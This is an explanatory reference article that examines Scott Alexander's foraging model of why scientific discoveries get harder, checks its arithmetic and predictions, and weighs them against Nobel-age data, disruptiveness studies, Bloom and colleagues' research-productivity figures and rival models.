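# Scott Alexander's low-hanging fruit argument about declining research productivity

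## What does the post argue, and do its predictions follow from its model?

According to the low-hanging fruit argument, discoveries get harder mainly because people have already made the easy ones. Scott Alexander's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* (2022) models scientists as foragers who strip the ground around their camp and have to walk further each day to find food. The argument matters for AI forecasts because AI systems have begun to do AI research. If each improvement takes more research than the one before, a huge new supply of artificial researchers may produce much less progress than their number suggests.

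Two terms recur in that debate. Research productivity, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues use the phrase, is the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers (research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage). If a technology improves by 10% a year with 100 researchers, and later needs 1,000 to improve at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to a tenth of what it was. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so faster. The computer scientist I. J. Good used the phrase in 1964, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop. The participants broadly agreed that such a loop is possible, but disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Alexander's 2022 post does not discuss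 AI doing research or cite Bloom, though he had discussed the economists' work in "Is Science Slowing Down?" (2018).

### The dispute over missing geniuses

The post grew out of an argument about education. In *Why we stopped making Einsteins* (2022), the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel starts from the disappointment that no golden age followed when most of the world got essentially free access to human knowledge during the 2000s. He also points to a chart of the number of acclaimed scientists and artists divided by the "effective population", meaning the people with enough education and access to contribute. The ratio falls until 1950, when the data end.

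Hoel blames the loss of what he calls aristocratic tutoring, in which an adult expert, often living in the house, spent long hours teaching one child and discussing ideas with them. Bertrand Russell had a series of such tutors and did not attend school until he was 16. John Stuart Mill's father tutored him. Einstein had a family tutor, Max Talmud, who introduced him to geometry at 12. Hoel considers the rival explanation that ideas are getting harder to find, and grants that some data support it, but he doubts that it explains the whole decline. First, ideas would have had to get harder to find over 25 years by just enough to cancel the effect of the internet's arrival. Second, the explanation seems to him especially weak for music and fiction, which also show a decline.

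Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Contra Hoel On Aristocratic Tutoring* (2022) that even if half of past geniuses had aristocratic tutors and owed everything to them, the end of tutoring would only halve the supply of geniuses. Hoel was describing a much steeper fall. Alexander listed Newton, Mozart, Darwin, Pasteur, Dickens and Edison as people whose schooling did not fit the pattern. He added that intensive tutoring is still common in music, yet people cite music as a typical field in decline.

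Alexander's own explanation, which he called "maximally boring", had three parts. First, good ideas are harder to find. Archimedes could become famous by noticing the water rise in his bath, while a mathematician today needs a proof of several hundred pages. Second, society still finds many ideas, but only by employing roughly ten times as many researchers, so several people work out parts of a theory before any one of them can present all of it. Third, people now celebrate genius less and prefer to credit collaborators and staff. Only the first part is the low-hanging fruit argument. The other two would make famous names rarer even if every researcher today found as much as a researcher in 1850, so a shortage of famous names is rather weak evidence that good ideas have become harder to find.

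Alexander anticipated the model in the same reply, when he discussed AI. He thought the field had its share of recognised giants, such as Geoffrey Hinton, because it was new and fairly small. He proposed measuring a field's age in researcher-lifetimes instead of calendar years, and suggested that biology in Darwin's day may have been younger by that measure than AI was in 2022.

In *Objections to the importance of aristocratic tutoring* (2022), Hoel complained that Alexander was attacking a single-cause theory Hoel had never held. He accepted that ideas are getting harder to find and called tutoring the missing piece of the puzzle. He also contested the list of names, arguing that Mozart learned from his father, that Edison learned from his mother, a former schoolteacher, and that Cambridge in Newton's time taught largely through tutors. He more or less conceded Pasteur. A comment beneath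 the essay, evidently Alexander's, replies that if lessons from a parent count, then millions of home-schooled children are getting aristocratic tutoring now, and the practice has not disappeared. That seems the better argument on this point. Alexander's follow-up post does not address Hoel's two doubts about the internet and the arts.

### The foraging model

The follow-up replaces the talk of geniuses with a mechanism. In its model, foragers set up camp. The camp represents what everyone knows at the start of life, and distance from camp represents how much a person must learn to reach a topic. At first there is food all around the camp. As the foragers eat it, the bare area grows, and eventually they have to travel far to find any.

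The day has twelve hours of light, which stand for a working life. Wolves eat anyone still outside at night. For simplicity, Alexander lets everyone teleport home, so only the outward walk takes time. Each hour of walking leaves one less hour for foraging, just as each year spent catching up with a field leaves one less year for discoveries. He admits that real scientists learn and discover at the same time, and that he separates the two for convenience.

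Height represents intelligence in the model. Fruit trees grow among the roots and grubs, and tall people can pick fruit that others cannot reach. The first seven-foot forager finds untouched fruit right next to the camp, even if the ground below is bare. Each height therefore has its own horizon, which is distant for ordinary people and close for giants. A new field is like an unknown cave full of mushrooms that somebody might discover just outside camp. For a while, the people exploring it do as well as the band did at the beginning.

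Alexander then gives a numerical example in which untouched ground yields 100 points an hour. The first forager doesn't have to walk, so she works all twelve hours and earns 1,200 points. Later, when the ground at the camp is bare and the ground six hours away is half depleted, a forager can walk six hours and work the other six at 50 points an hour, for 300 points. Or she can walk nine hours to ground that is a quarter depleted and work three hours at 75 points an hour, for 225.

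Alexander recognizes that no sensible forager would choose the nine-hour walk. He writes that some law must govern how depleted each place would be, and that his numbers violate it, but that he can't immediately work out the law. To allow for this, he assumes that some foragers are irrational.

### The missing law of depletion

The law is not hard to derive, and what follows is this reference's own working. Suppose that all foragers are identical, know the terrain, and go wherever a day's work pays best. If one spot paid more than another, people would crowd onto it and strip it until the advantage had gone. If a spot paid less, nobody would go there, and its depletion would stop. Every spot in use must therefore pay the same for a full day. Call that amount C. Someone who walks d hours has 12 − d hours left to forage, so the yield per hour at distance d must be

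yield = C / (12 − d), up to a maximum of 100.

The maximum is the yield of untouched ground, which begins at d = 12 − C/100. Nobody gains by walking beyond that edge. Taking Alexander's 300 points for the six-hour walk as given, C is 300 and the rest follows:

| Hours walked | Hours left | Yield per hour | Depletion | Day's take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 25 | 75% | 300 |
| 3 | 9 | 33 | 67% | 300 |
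| 6 | 6 | 50 | 50% | 300 |
| 9 | 3 | 100 | none | 300 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | none | 200 |

Alexander's figures break the rule both far from the camp and at the camp itself. They show the ground nine hours out as a quarter depleted, although nobody yet had a reason to go that far. They also show the ground at the camp as completely bare, although any forager getting less than 25 points an hour there would have done better to walk elsewhere.

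Under the rule, a field's history reduces to the decline of one number, C. C starts at 1,200, with everybody at the camp. The edge of the untouched ground is three hours away when C reaches 900, six hours away at 600, and nine at 300.

In this picture, the forager who never leaves camp gets exactly as much as the one who walks to the edge. Applied to science, this would mean that someone who spent a whole career on school geometry would discover as much as a specialist at the frontier, which is surely false (Alexander uses tenth-grade geometry as his own example of ground where new finds are very unlikely). Ecologists use a similar model, the "ideal free distribution", for animals choosing between feeding grounds. Its basic version assumes perfect knowledge and equal ability, and scientists have neither. The rule is therefore more useful as a consistency check on the post's arithmetic than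 as a description of research. It shows which conclusions follow from distance and depletion alone and which need further assumptions.

### Which of the five predictions follow

Alexander draws five predictions from the model:

1. Early scientists make more discoveries than later ones, and larger ones.
2. Early scientists are more often amateurs, and later ones professionals.
3. Early scientists make their discoveries at a younger age.
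4. These trends move more slowly for the most brilliant scientists.
5. The trends do not apply in fields that earlier generations had no means of practising.

The model directly implies that early scientists find more, since each forager takes home C and C only falls. But C is what one forager collects, and a camp of N foragers brings in N times C. If their number grows tenfold while C drops from 1,200 to 300, the camp collects two and a half times as much. Science as a whole can therefore speed up despite depletion. Depletion is also compatible with the bump that Hoel expected from the internet, because a sudden influx of able foragers would raise the total at once, then wear the gain away by stripping the ground faster. The post does not model a growing number of researchers, so it can't be used to estimate how large the bump should have been or how long it should have lasted.

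C, the amount found per person, also differs from what economists call research productivity, which is the percentage growth rate per researcher. A constant amount added each year to a growing stock is a shrinking percentage of it, so research productivity could fall even if C did not.

The claim that early discoveries are larger does not follow from the model, which includes the number of points but not their sizes. The claim needs the extra, plausible premise that foragers make the big finds first, perhaps because they can see them from further away.

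The prediction that the average age of discovery rises holds up well in the model. At first everyone forages from the start of the twelve-hour day, so the average find comes at hour six. A forager who walks for d hours before foraging makes her finds between hour d and hour twelve, on average at hour 6 + d/2. The overall average therefore rises as soon as anyone walks, and for those who walk nine hours the average is hour 10.5. Under the equal-pay rule, the young can still make discoveries near camp, so only the average has to rise. Alexander mentions the usual rival explanation, that scientists need connections and their own laboratory before they get credit, and says he has not done the work to distinguish the two.

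The prediction about brilliance follows too, and the rule gives the size of the effect. Alexander's brilliant scientist may learn faster or may see what others missed. A fast learner is like a forager who walks at twice the normal speed. With C at 300, she reaches the untouched ground in four and a half hours instead of nine, works there for seven and a half, and earns 750 points. Her take has dropped from 1,200 to 750, while the ordinary forager's has dropped to 300. Even if C fell to almost nothing, she would still earn about 600. Scientists with unusual insight, the tall foragers, do better still, as long as there are few of them. If many foragers were seven feet tall, they would strip the high branches just as everyone else stripped the ground. Alexander says he does not really know how to test any of this.

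The post's exemption for new fields is nearly true by definition. Alexander's example is machine learning, where Newton and Einstein could not have made the easy discoveries because they had no TPUs (Google's chips for AI work). The model adds a reason to expect the good period to be short. A fresh cave beside the camp yields 1,200 points a day when everywhere else yields 300, so identical foragers should move there until the cave's yield falls to 25 points an hour as well. How long that takes depends on the size of the cave and the number of foragers, neither of which the post specifies. The post also treats the cave as a lucky find, whereas *science is mining not foraging*, a response on the forum LessWrong, treats opening new ground as a normal result of research.

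### The weaver and the full-time forager

Of the post's predictions, only the one about amateurs does not follow from its model. Alexander compares a full-time forager with a weaver who forages for two hours a day. On fresh ground they collect in proportion to their hours, so the weaver gets 200 points and the full-timer gets 1,200, a ratio of 1 to 6. In a later scenario, the ground at the camp is 99% depleted and the ground three hours away is 50% depleted. The weaver can't reach the better ground in her two hours, so she stays near the camp and collects 2 points. The full-timer walks for three hours, forages for nine and collects 450, which widens the ratio to 1 to 225.

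That gap comes entirely from the choice of numbers. With C at 300, the ground at the camp yields 25 points an hour, so the weaver gets 50 points to a full-timer's 300, which is the 1 to 6 ratio of their hours. The ratio is the same with the 450 points from Alexander's own example, where the ground at the camp would yield 37.5 an hour and the weaver would get 75 points to a full-timer's 450. In general, a forager with h hours gets h/12 of a full-timer's points at every stage of depletion. Full-timers would not deplete the ground at the camp to 1 point an hour while ground three hours away still yielded 50, because they would do better to walk there as soon as the camp yielded less than 37.5.

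So the claim that amateurs fall further behind needs an added assumption. There are at least two candidates.

One is that the part-timers deplete the land near camp themselves. Weavers cannot follow the full-timers outward, so if there are many of them, they keep working this land after it has stopped being worth a full-timer's time. Suppose they do this out to a distance of b hours. The yield at that boundary is C/(12 − b), a weaver has 2 − b hours left to use it, and competition among weavers reduces every nearer spot to the same poor daily haul. A full-timer then gathers (12 − b)/(2 − b) times as much as a weaver. The weaver-to-full-timer ratio is 1 to 11 when b is one hour and 1 to 21 when b is an hour and a half. To reach Alexander's 1 to 225, the weavers would need to have overworked everything out to about one hour and 57 minutes of their two-hour range. The effect is in the direction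 he wanted, but it depends on a surplus of amateurs, which makes it an awkward explanation for why there are so few.

The other candidate is that large finds survive only on untouched ground. This is closer to Alexander's wording, since he asks which of the two women is more likely to come across a giant nest of ostrich eggs, although his calculation then counts ordinary points. Once C reaches 1,000, the untouched ground lies beyond the weaver's two-hour limit and she finds no more nests, while the full-timer has lost only a sixth of her original income. This cutoff is too abrupt as a rule about science, and Alexander himself mentions a recent amateur result in mathematics, Aubrey de Grey's on the chromatic number. A softer version, in which big finds become scarce on worked ground but don't vanish, would probably produce the trend he describes, but it needs an assumption about how discoveries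 are distributed that does not follow from the walking distances alone.

Alexander valued the model as a purely mechanical account of trends that most people suspect are political. Some writers blame the decline of amateurs on an establishment obsessed with credentials, and the decline of young discoverers on rule by the old. With the corrected sums, his mechanical explanation still works well for the decline of young discoverers, but the emphasis on credentials could explain more of the decline of amateurs. He guessed, without a calculation, that the trends are about 75% mechanical and 25% political, and said people could change his mind by disproving some of the model's testable claims.

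## Do the history of science and rival models support it?

Of the five predictions, the one about age has by far the best evidence. Alexander's post quotes a single figure for it, a mean age of 48 for Nobel Prize-winning work in physics since 1980. The figure comes from *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011). The economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg took 525 winners of the science prizes up to 2008 and worked out how old each was when doing the work, as opposed to when collecting the prize. The mean age rose in all three fields:

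| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

In the early years about a fifth of the winners had done their prizewinning work before turning 30, but by the end of the century almost none had.

The figures for the later years are probably a little too high. Winners wait about 17 years for the prize on average, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, and the committees do not select people who have already died. Someone whose work dates from 1990 had to win within 18 years to enter Jones and Weinberg's data. The data therefore leave out people who will wait 30 or 40 years, most of whom did their work young, since older scientists are less likely to live that long.

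An earlier study, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), covers both prizewinners and 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology that list each advance by year. In both groups, the mean age at the time of the achievement rose by about 6 years over the century, or about 8 after adjusting for field and country of birth. The aging of the population accounts for roughly 40% of the rise. Jones attributes the rest to a later start. He estimates that great achievers began their active careers at about age 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, while their productivity in middle age and beyond hardly changed. This fits Alexander's argument that researchers now take longer to reach the frontier of knowledge and so have less time to extend it.

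Jones calculates that the late start cuts a researcher's lifetime potential by 30%. He compares this with a fall of about 70% in what each research worker contributes to productivity growth, and attributes nearly half of the fall to the late start. That share looks high, because the effects of the late start and any other causes multiply. If shorter careers reduce output from 100 to 70, other causes must then reduce it from 70 to 30, a cut of more than half.

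### A longer climb or a longer queue?

A rising age also fits the rival explanation Alexander mentions, that young scientists have to wait for their own laboratories and for credit. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have found the cause, but they name the norms and institutions of science as one possibility.

Jones's own explanation is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount a researcher must learn before discovering anything new. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that people can cope by training for longer, or by mastering a narrower area and relying on teammates for the rest. This suggests a test based on training time (E), the breadth of a person's expertise (b) and the distance to the frontier (D), where E = b × D. A longer queue for jobs could raise E by itself, but if E rises while b falls, D must have risen.

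Jones finds that pattern in American patents from 1975 to 2000. Inventors' age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century, inventing teams grew by more than 10% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. He considers it hard to avoid the conclusion that the frontier has moved away. The evidence is good, but it leaves room for other explanations. Employers and grant committees that prefer specialists would also narrow people's expertise, and expensive equipment would also enlarge teams.

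Jones has two further arguments against the queue. The first is that prizewinning economists have aged too, and they rarely need large grants. The second uses the world wars as natural experiments. Future laureates who were between degrees when a war broke out finished their doctorates about two years late. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their discoveries two or three years later, though the First World War had little effect on the age of discovery. Jones infers that scientists can't skip training. But the wars would have caused the same delay if a doctorate were only an entry requirement, so the evidence fits both explanations.

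Physics in the 1920s and 1930s provides a better comparison. The share of physics laureates who had done their winning work by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. The share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Chemistry and medicine had no such bump. The obvious cause is quantum mechanics, which made much of the older physics less necessary. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, yet he developed matrix mechanics at 23. Jones and Weinberg also found that leading physics papers of the period cited unusually recent work, and that individual physicists shifted toward citing newer work during their careers.

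If waiting for senior scientists to give up control explained the bump, senior physicists would have had to relax their control for a couple of decades while senior chemists did not. Theorists need no laboratory, and those in the data made their discoveries 4.4 years younger than experimenters, so a shift towards theory explains part of the bump. However, the bump also appears among experimenters alone. For this episode at least, the time needed to reach the research frontier is the better explanation.

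A cleaner test would compare an old field with a new one that has the same universities, funders and equipment costs. People in the new field should make their first independent discoveries younger if the main delay is learning what is already known, but at about the same age if it is waiting for a laboratory of their own. Another test would give randomly chosen young researchers their own laboratories early and see whether they discover as much as older researchers. Without such a comparison, Alexander's split between mechanical and political causes remains a guess.

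### Amateurs, prodigies and machine learning

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* supports its claim that amateurs have declined only with examples. It lists van Leeuwenhoek, a businessman; Lavoisier, an aristocrat; Bayes, a minister; and Franklin, a printer among other things, with de Grey as a rare modern case. It doesn't say what share of researchers were amateurs in each period. When hardly anyone could earn a living from research, amateurs made most discoveries because they were most of the researchers. Their share of discoveries would have fallen as paid posts multiplied, even if easy discoveries had not become scarcer. Supporting the model would require comparing how much amateurs and professionals discovered per hour, then and now.

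The evidence on brilliance is even weaker. Alexander mentions that John von Neumann was the youngest lecturer ever at the University of Berlin and Terence Tao the youngest professor ever at UCLA, but their ages at appointment don't show whether the trend is slower for such people. In Jones's figures, the starting age of great achievers rose by eight years over the century, while ordinary inventors' age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century. If brilliance protected people from the trend, the great achievers should show the smaller rise. The two series measure different things over different periods, so the comparison is too rough to refute the prediction, but it doesn't support it.

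Alexander proposed that great discoveries in machine learning, as a new field, should come at younger ages. He looked at who had won its top prizes and concluded "I can't tell". The winners seemed to be older people with long careers, such as pioneers of reinforcement learning (training by reward) from the 1990s. But prizes come late, so a winner's age is a poor guide to age at discovery. He suggested comparing how old researchers were when they wrote the most cited papers in each field, but worried that fashion would skew the result, since a field may attract young people simply because it is popular with them. The study he quotes for the age of 48 contains a better case, the quantum bump, in which a new area within an old science made discoverers younger for a time, as he would predict.

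### Are discoveries getting smaller?

The best-known evidence that discoveries have shrunk is a 2023 paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. Across almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, they found a long decline in "disruptiveness", which they measured with the CD index. The index looks at the publications that appear in the five years after a given paper. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

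CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The score ranges from 1, when later papers cite the paper but none of its sources, to −1, when they always cite it together with its sources. If ten later papers cite only the paper, five cite both it and its sources, and five cite only its sources, the score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the result to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero and the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with that top score out of the published histogram, although they still counted in the averages. Most such records were wrong, since 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents in random samples of 100 did have references in the original document. As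 databases became more complete, false top scores became rarer and the average fell. Without the top-scoring records, the decline almost vanishes for papers and shrinks substantially for patents. The decline also appeared when Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random.

Park and colleagues' reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), includes a regression that adjusts for works without references. The yearly estimates for papers still fall, from around zero in the late 1940s to about −0.013 in 1969. That is a small change on a scale from −1 to 1, and having no recorded references raises a paper's score by 0.69 in the same regression. These figures support a decline, but they give little support for a steep one.

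In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the criticism that the index may also track changing citation habits. Longer reference lists would lower scores, since an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite a new result together with its sources. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, does not count as disruptive by this measure.

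Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, the scientists rated the later discoveries roughly as important as the earlier ones. The number of scientists grew enormously over that period. This fits Alexander's claim that each scientist finds less, but not his claim that early discoveries were larger.

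### Mining instead of foraging

The post *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?* says that Alexander "treats scientific ideas as nonrenewable". The LessWrong reply that compares science to mining drops this assumption. In its model, people start in a small cave surrounded by rock and dig outwards for ore. Digging removes rock but also exposes more of it, just as research produces new tools and questions. Newton had no TPUs because nobody had yet done the research that led to them.

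The reply more or less accepts Alexander's predictions about amateurs, age and brilliance, and treats his exception for new fields as the normal case. It rejects his prediction that early scientists make more and larger discoveries. Valuable discoveries need not be the easiest to reach, and a cheap way of making ammonia was worth far more than many earlier findings. Later researchers can also see where their predecessors failed and avoid repeating those failures. Progress on famous old questions will still look slow, because the ones that were easy to ask and easy to answer have already been answered. Someone who judges science by the questions that remain will therefore overestimate the slowdown.

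How much new rock digging exposes depends on geometry. In one dimension, a tunnel's face stays the same size, so extra diggers barely help. In more dimensions the face grows, but it may not grow fast enough to make room for everybody. The author suspects that science has many dimensions but can't prove it. If the mine is a rounded hole in n dimensions, its surface grows as its volume to the power (n − 1)/n. In three dimensions, doubling the volume multiplies the surface by 1.59, so if the number of researchers has also doubled, each has a fifth less rock face. In ten dimensions, each has only 7% less. If the mine is a network of narrow tunnels, the surface can grow as fast as the volume, and each researcher's share doesn't shrink. Mining can therefore also produce falling returns per researcher, though more slowly than foraging.

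The model's weak point is its assumption that learning is much faster than discovery. The author estimates that a capable person needs a year or two to start contributing to work on transformers, the design behind today's language models. That may be true of transformers, but if it were true of science generally, it would be hard to explain why active careers came to start eight years later. The reply keeps Alexander's prediction about age but removes most of his reason for it.

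### Mastroianni's objection

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni rejects the low-hanging fruit argument entirely. In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise* (2022), he argues that old discoveries look easy only in hindsight, and that scientists have wrongly announced the end of their fields before. In the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum theory, the physicist Albert Michelson expected future discoveries to lie in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Mastroianni adds that failed replications reopen questions that seemed settled, and that better tools make difficult discoveries easier. He also disputes the burden of knowledge, arguing that new knowledge condenses and replaces the old, so a student can do evolutionary biology without reading Darwin. If science has slowed, he would blame hypercompetitive careers and peer review, which keep out people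 with strange ideas.

Mastroianni's own notebook records 59 research ideas that he proposed to his adviser over two years, two of which became projects. One of his published studies asked whether conversations end when people want them to, which somebody could have tested a century ago. Of the rejected ideas, he and his adviser dropped 26%, or about 15, because someone had already done them. For a young science, this is consistent with both Alexander's model and Mastroianni's claim that plenty of low-hanging fruit remains.

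In a comment beneath the essay, Trevor Klee gives what seems the best short answer, which is that running out of ideas is different from having picked the low-hanging fruit. The failed predictions of the 1890s count only against the claim that ideas are running out. Physics did have a revolution, but afterward the age at which physicists made their discoveries rose again, well past its old level. If compression had kept pace with new knowledge, training should not have lengthened while expertise narrowed. The institutions Mastroianni dislikes may be to blame for some of that, but he offers no measurement to show that they are to blame for most of it.

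### Does new ground open fast enough?

*when do ideas get easier to find* recounts how the historian of physics Gerald Holton had modelled both possibilities by 1962. In his first model, explorers search an ocean with a fixed number of islands, so each find leaves fewer for the rest. In his second, an island may turn out to be a peninsula of unknown land. Röntgen seemed to have found all the main facts about X-rays in 1895. But in 1912 von Laue and two colleagues found that crystals diffract X-rays, which transformed the study of both. Particle accelerators improved exponentially for decades, although each design soon levelled off, because new designs kept replacing old ones. Holton thought this depended on researchers being able to learn from neighbouring fields.

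Depletion and renewal both happen, and the models differ on which is faster. Renewal looks rare in the Nobel data. Over a century in three sciences, only quantum mechanics made discoverers markedly younger, and the effect faded within a few decades. But the prizes follow old disciplines, where depletion should be worst. Narayanan and Kapoor list computer science, climate science and network science among the new fields of the past century, and argue that low-hanging fruit can at best partly explain slowdowns within fields. A count limited to physics misses a physicist who leaves for computer science and finds easy problems there. Settling the matter would require adding up the output of old and new fields in a common unit and dividing it by the effort spent on all of them.

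## What did Bloom and colleagues measure, and does it show that easy discoveries have run out?

Economists already use total factor productivity (TFP) as a crude common unit for the output of old and new fields. TFP is the part of an economy's output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and most growth theories attribute its rise to new ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) compared TFP growth with the research effort behind it, and made the same comparison for single technologies. They concluded that research productivity is falling sharply everywhere they looked.

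Their method rests on one equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by wages, because a laboratory needs a bigger budget to employ the same people as wages rise. If a laboratory's spending goes from $10 million to $60 million while the wage goes from $50,000 to $100,000, its effective researchers increase from 200 to 600. They also count money spent on equipment as the number of people it could have hired.

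Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell to less than 1/18 of its 1971 level. That is a fall of nearly 7% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

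Bloom and colleagues studied single products because economy-wide figures could show research productivity falling even if each product were as easy to improve as ever. This would happen if the number of products grew as fast as the number of researchers, leaving the same number of people improving each product.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The table gives the main results as summarised by Bui (2025) in a set of slides that shares the paper's title, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The crop figures count only research on seeds, and the medical figures measure effort by the number of clinical trials.

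| Case | Measure of output | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 11-fold | 4-fold |
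| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| 149 public companies, four decades | Sales revenue | 14-fold | 40-fold |

Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen is more reliable than their estimates of how much. When they add research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the fall for corn shrinks from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rises. When they count all medical publications instead of clinical trials, research productivity for cancer as a whole falls only 1.2-fold, and it was rising until the mid-1980s. The company figures probably exaggerate the decline, since a firm that has traded for forty years is usually past its fastest growth. Census data on manufacturers show a smaller total fall, about 2.2-fold, but it is still rapid at 7.8% a year. Counting scientists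 directly, instead of dividing spending by wages, gives a fall of 6% a year, so the wage adjustment does not create the result.

Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, according to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk magazine that disputes the usual reading of these figures. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 5.1% a year, halving roughly every 14 years.

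They then ask how steeply research gets harder as technology advances, which is what β measures. If A is the level of technology, then

growth rate = constant × effective researchers / A^β.

β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. It is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips and 5.1/1.5, or about 3.4, for the economy. Each time the technology doubles, the number of researchers needed to keep it growing at the same rate is multiplied by 2^β. Each doubling of chip density therefore requires about 14% more researchers, while each doubling of TFP requires more than ten times as many. Research productivity falls faster per year in chips only because chip density doubles every two years, while TFP takes about 46 years to double.

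### Percentages and headcounts

An obvious objection to the method is that it compares a percentage with a headcount. Alexander heard people raise this with Michael Webb, one of the paper's authors, at a conference organised by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen. He reported Webb's answer in "Is Science Slowing Down?" (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Webb replied that each discovery should improve a chip by a percentage. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a maker fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If discoveries work like that, and each researcher makes as many as before, 18 times as many researchers should produce 18 times the percentage growth.

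In *Should-Read*, a short note on an early version of the paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) accepted that ideas were getting harder to find by this benchmark but asked why anyone should adopt it. For chips, the choice of benchmark determines whether research productivity fell or rose. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year rose more than 100,000-fold.

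Measuring growth in absolute terms instead of percentages matters much less for the economy than for chips. Absolute output per researcher changes at the rate of research productivity plus the growth rate of the technology. In chips that is −6.8% + 35%, a rise of about 28% a year. For TFP it is −5.1% + 1.5%, a fall of 3.6% a year, so the absolute gain per researcher still halves about every 19 years. In general, absolute output per researcher rises if β is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. The medical cases don't depend on percentages either, because Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved. DeLong's doubt is therefore serious for Moore's law, the paper's most famous example, but it does not remove the decline elsewhere.

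Measurement error is also unlikely to explain the decline in research productivity. In most of the cases, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often. A growth rate of 2% would reach 64% after five doublings, or about 65 years. Statisticians may well miss a percentage point of growth, but they could hardly miss growth that fast.

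### Alexander's null hypothesis

Alexander accepts the figures but questions whether they are surprising. In "Is Science Slowing Down?" he recalls three explanations from the conference. One was that only the best researchers make progress, and they would be in the field anyway, so expanding it adds careerists who contribute little. Another was that long postdocs, grant applications and clueless funders have made academic research less effective. The third was that the low-hanging fruit has already been picked. He contrasts phosphorus, which a man discovered in the 1670s by examining his own urine, with element 117, which required a specially made isotope, facilities in two countries and a global team of theorists.

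He favoured the third, and also argued that constant progress from exponentially rising inputs should be the null hypothesis, the result to expect before seeing the data. He defends this by working out what would follow if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers. The US economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and the country now has about 25 times as many researchers, so growth would be 50% a year. A person earning $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Similarly, if ten founders of psychology made ten discoveries that each deserved a page in an introductory textbook, today's 100,000 or so experimental psychologists should make 100,000 such discoveries per generation.

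The growth example works well against the idea that output is proportional to headcount. The psychology example is weaker because an introductory textbook has room for a limited number of great insights, however many psychologists there are. Neither example shows why output per researcher falls, and Alexander concedes that his null hypothesis doesn't explain it either.

One of his other examples suggests a possible mechanism. Marathon records have improved at a steady or slowing pace, although the number of races and potential runners has grown enormously. If each runner is a random draw from a fixed distribution of ability, fewer runners can beat the record as it improves. For many common distributions, improving the record by another fixed amount takes something like a doubling of all past attempts, so steady progress requires exponentially more runners. The easy improvements run out even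 though there is no stock of fast times to use up. Research would behave similarly if scientists tried ideas more or less at random and kept the best. This version of the low-hanging fruit argument doesn't require a limited supply of discoveries.

Alexander uses ancient Greece, which by his rough estimate had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, to rule out the other two explanations. He argues that population growth should have produced more geniuses as well as more careerists, and that bad PhD programmes can't explain a decline that began in ancient Greece. But a cause that can't explain the decline over two thousand years may still explain much of it over the last ninety. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?*, a blog reply, makes roughly this objection, arguing that all three causes operate together. It adds that progress depends on the number of independent attempts,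 so a thousand researchers who share the same assumptions may add little, but it offers no data on how much this matters.

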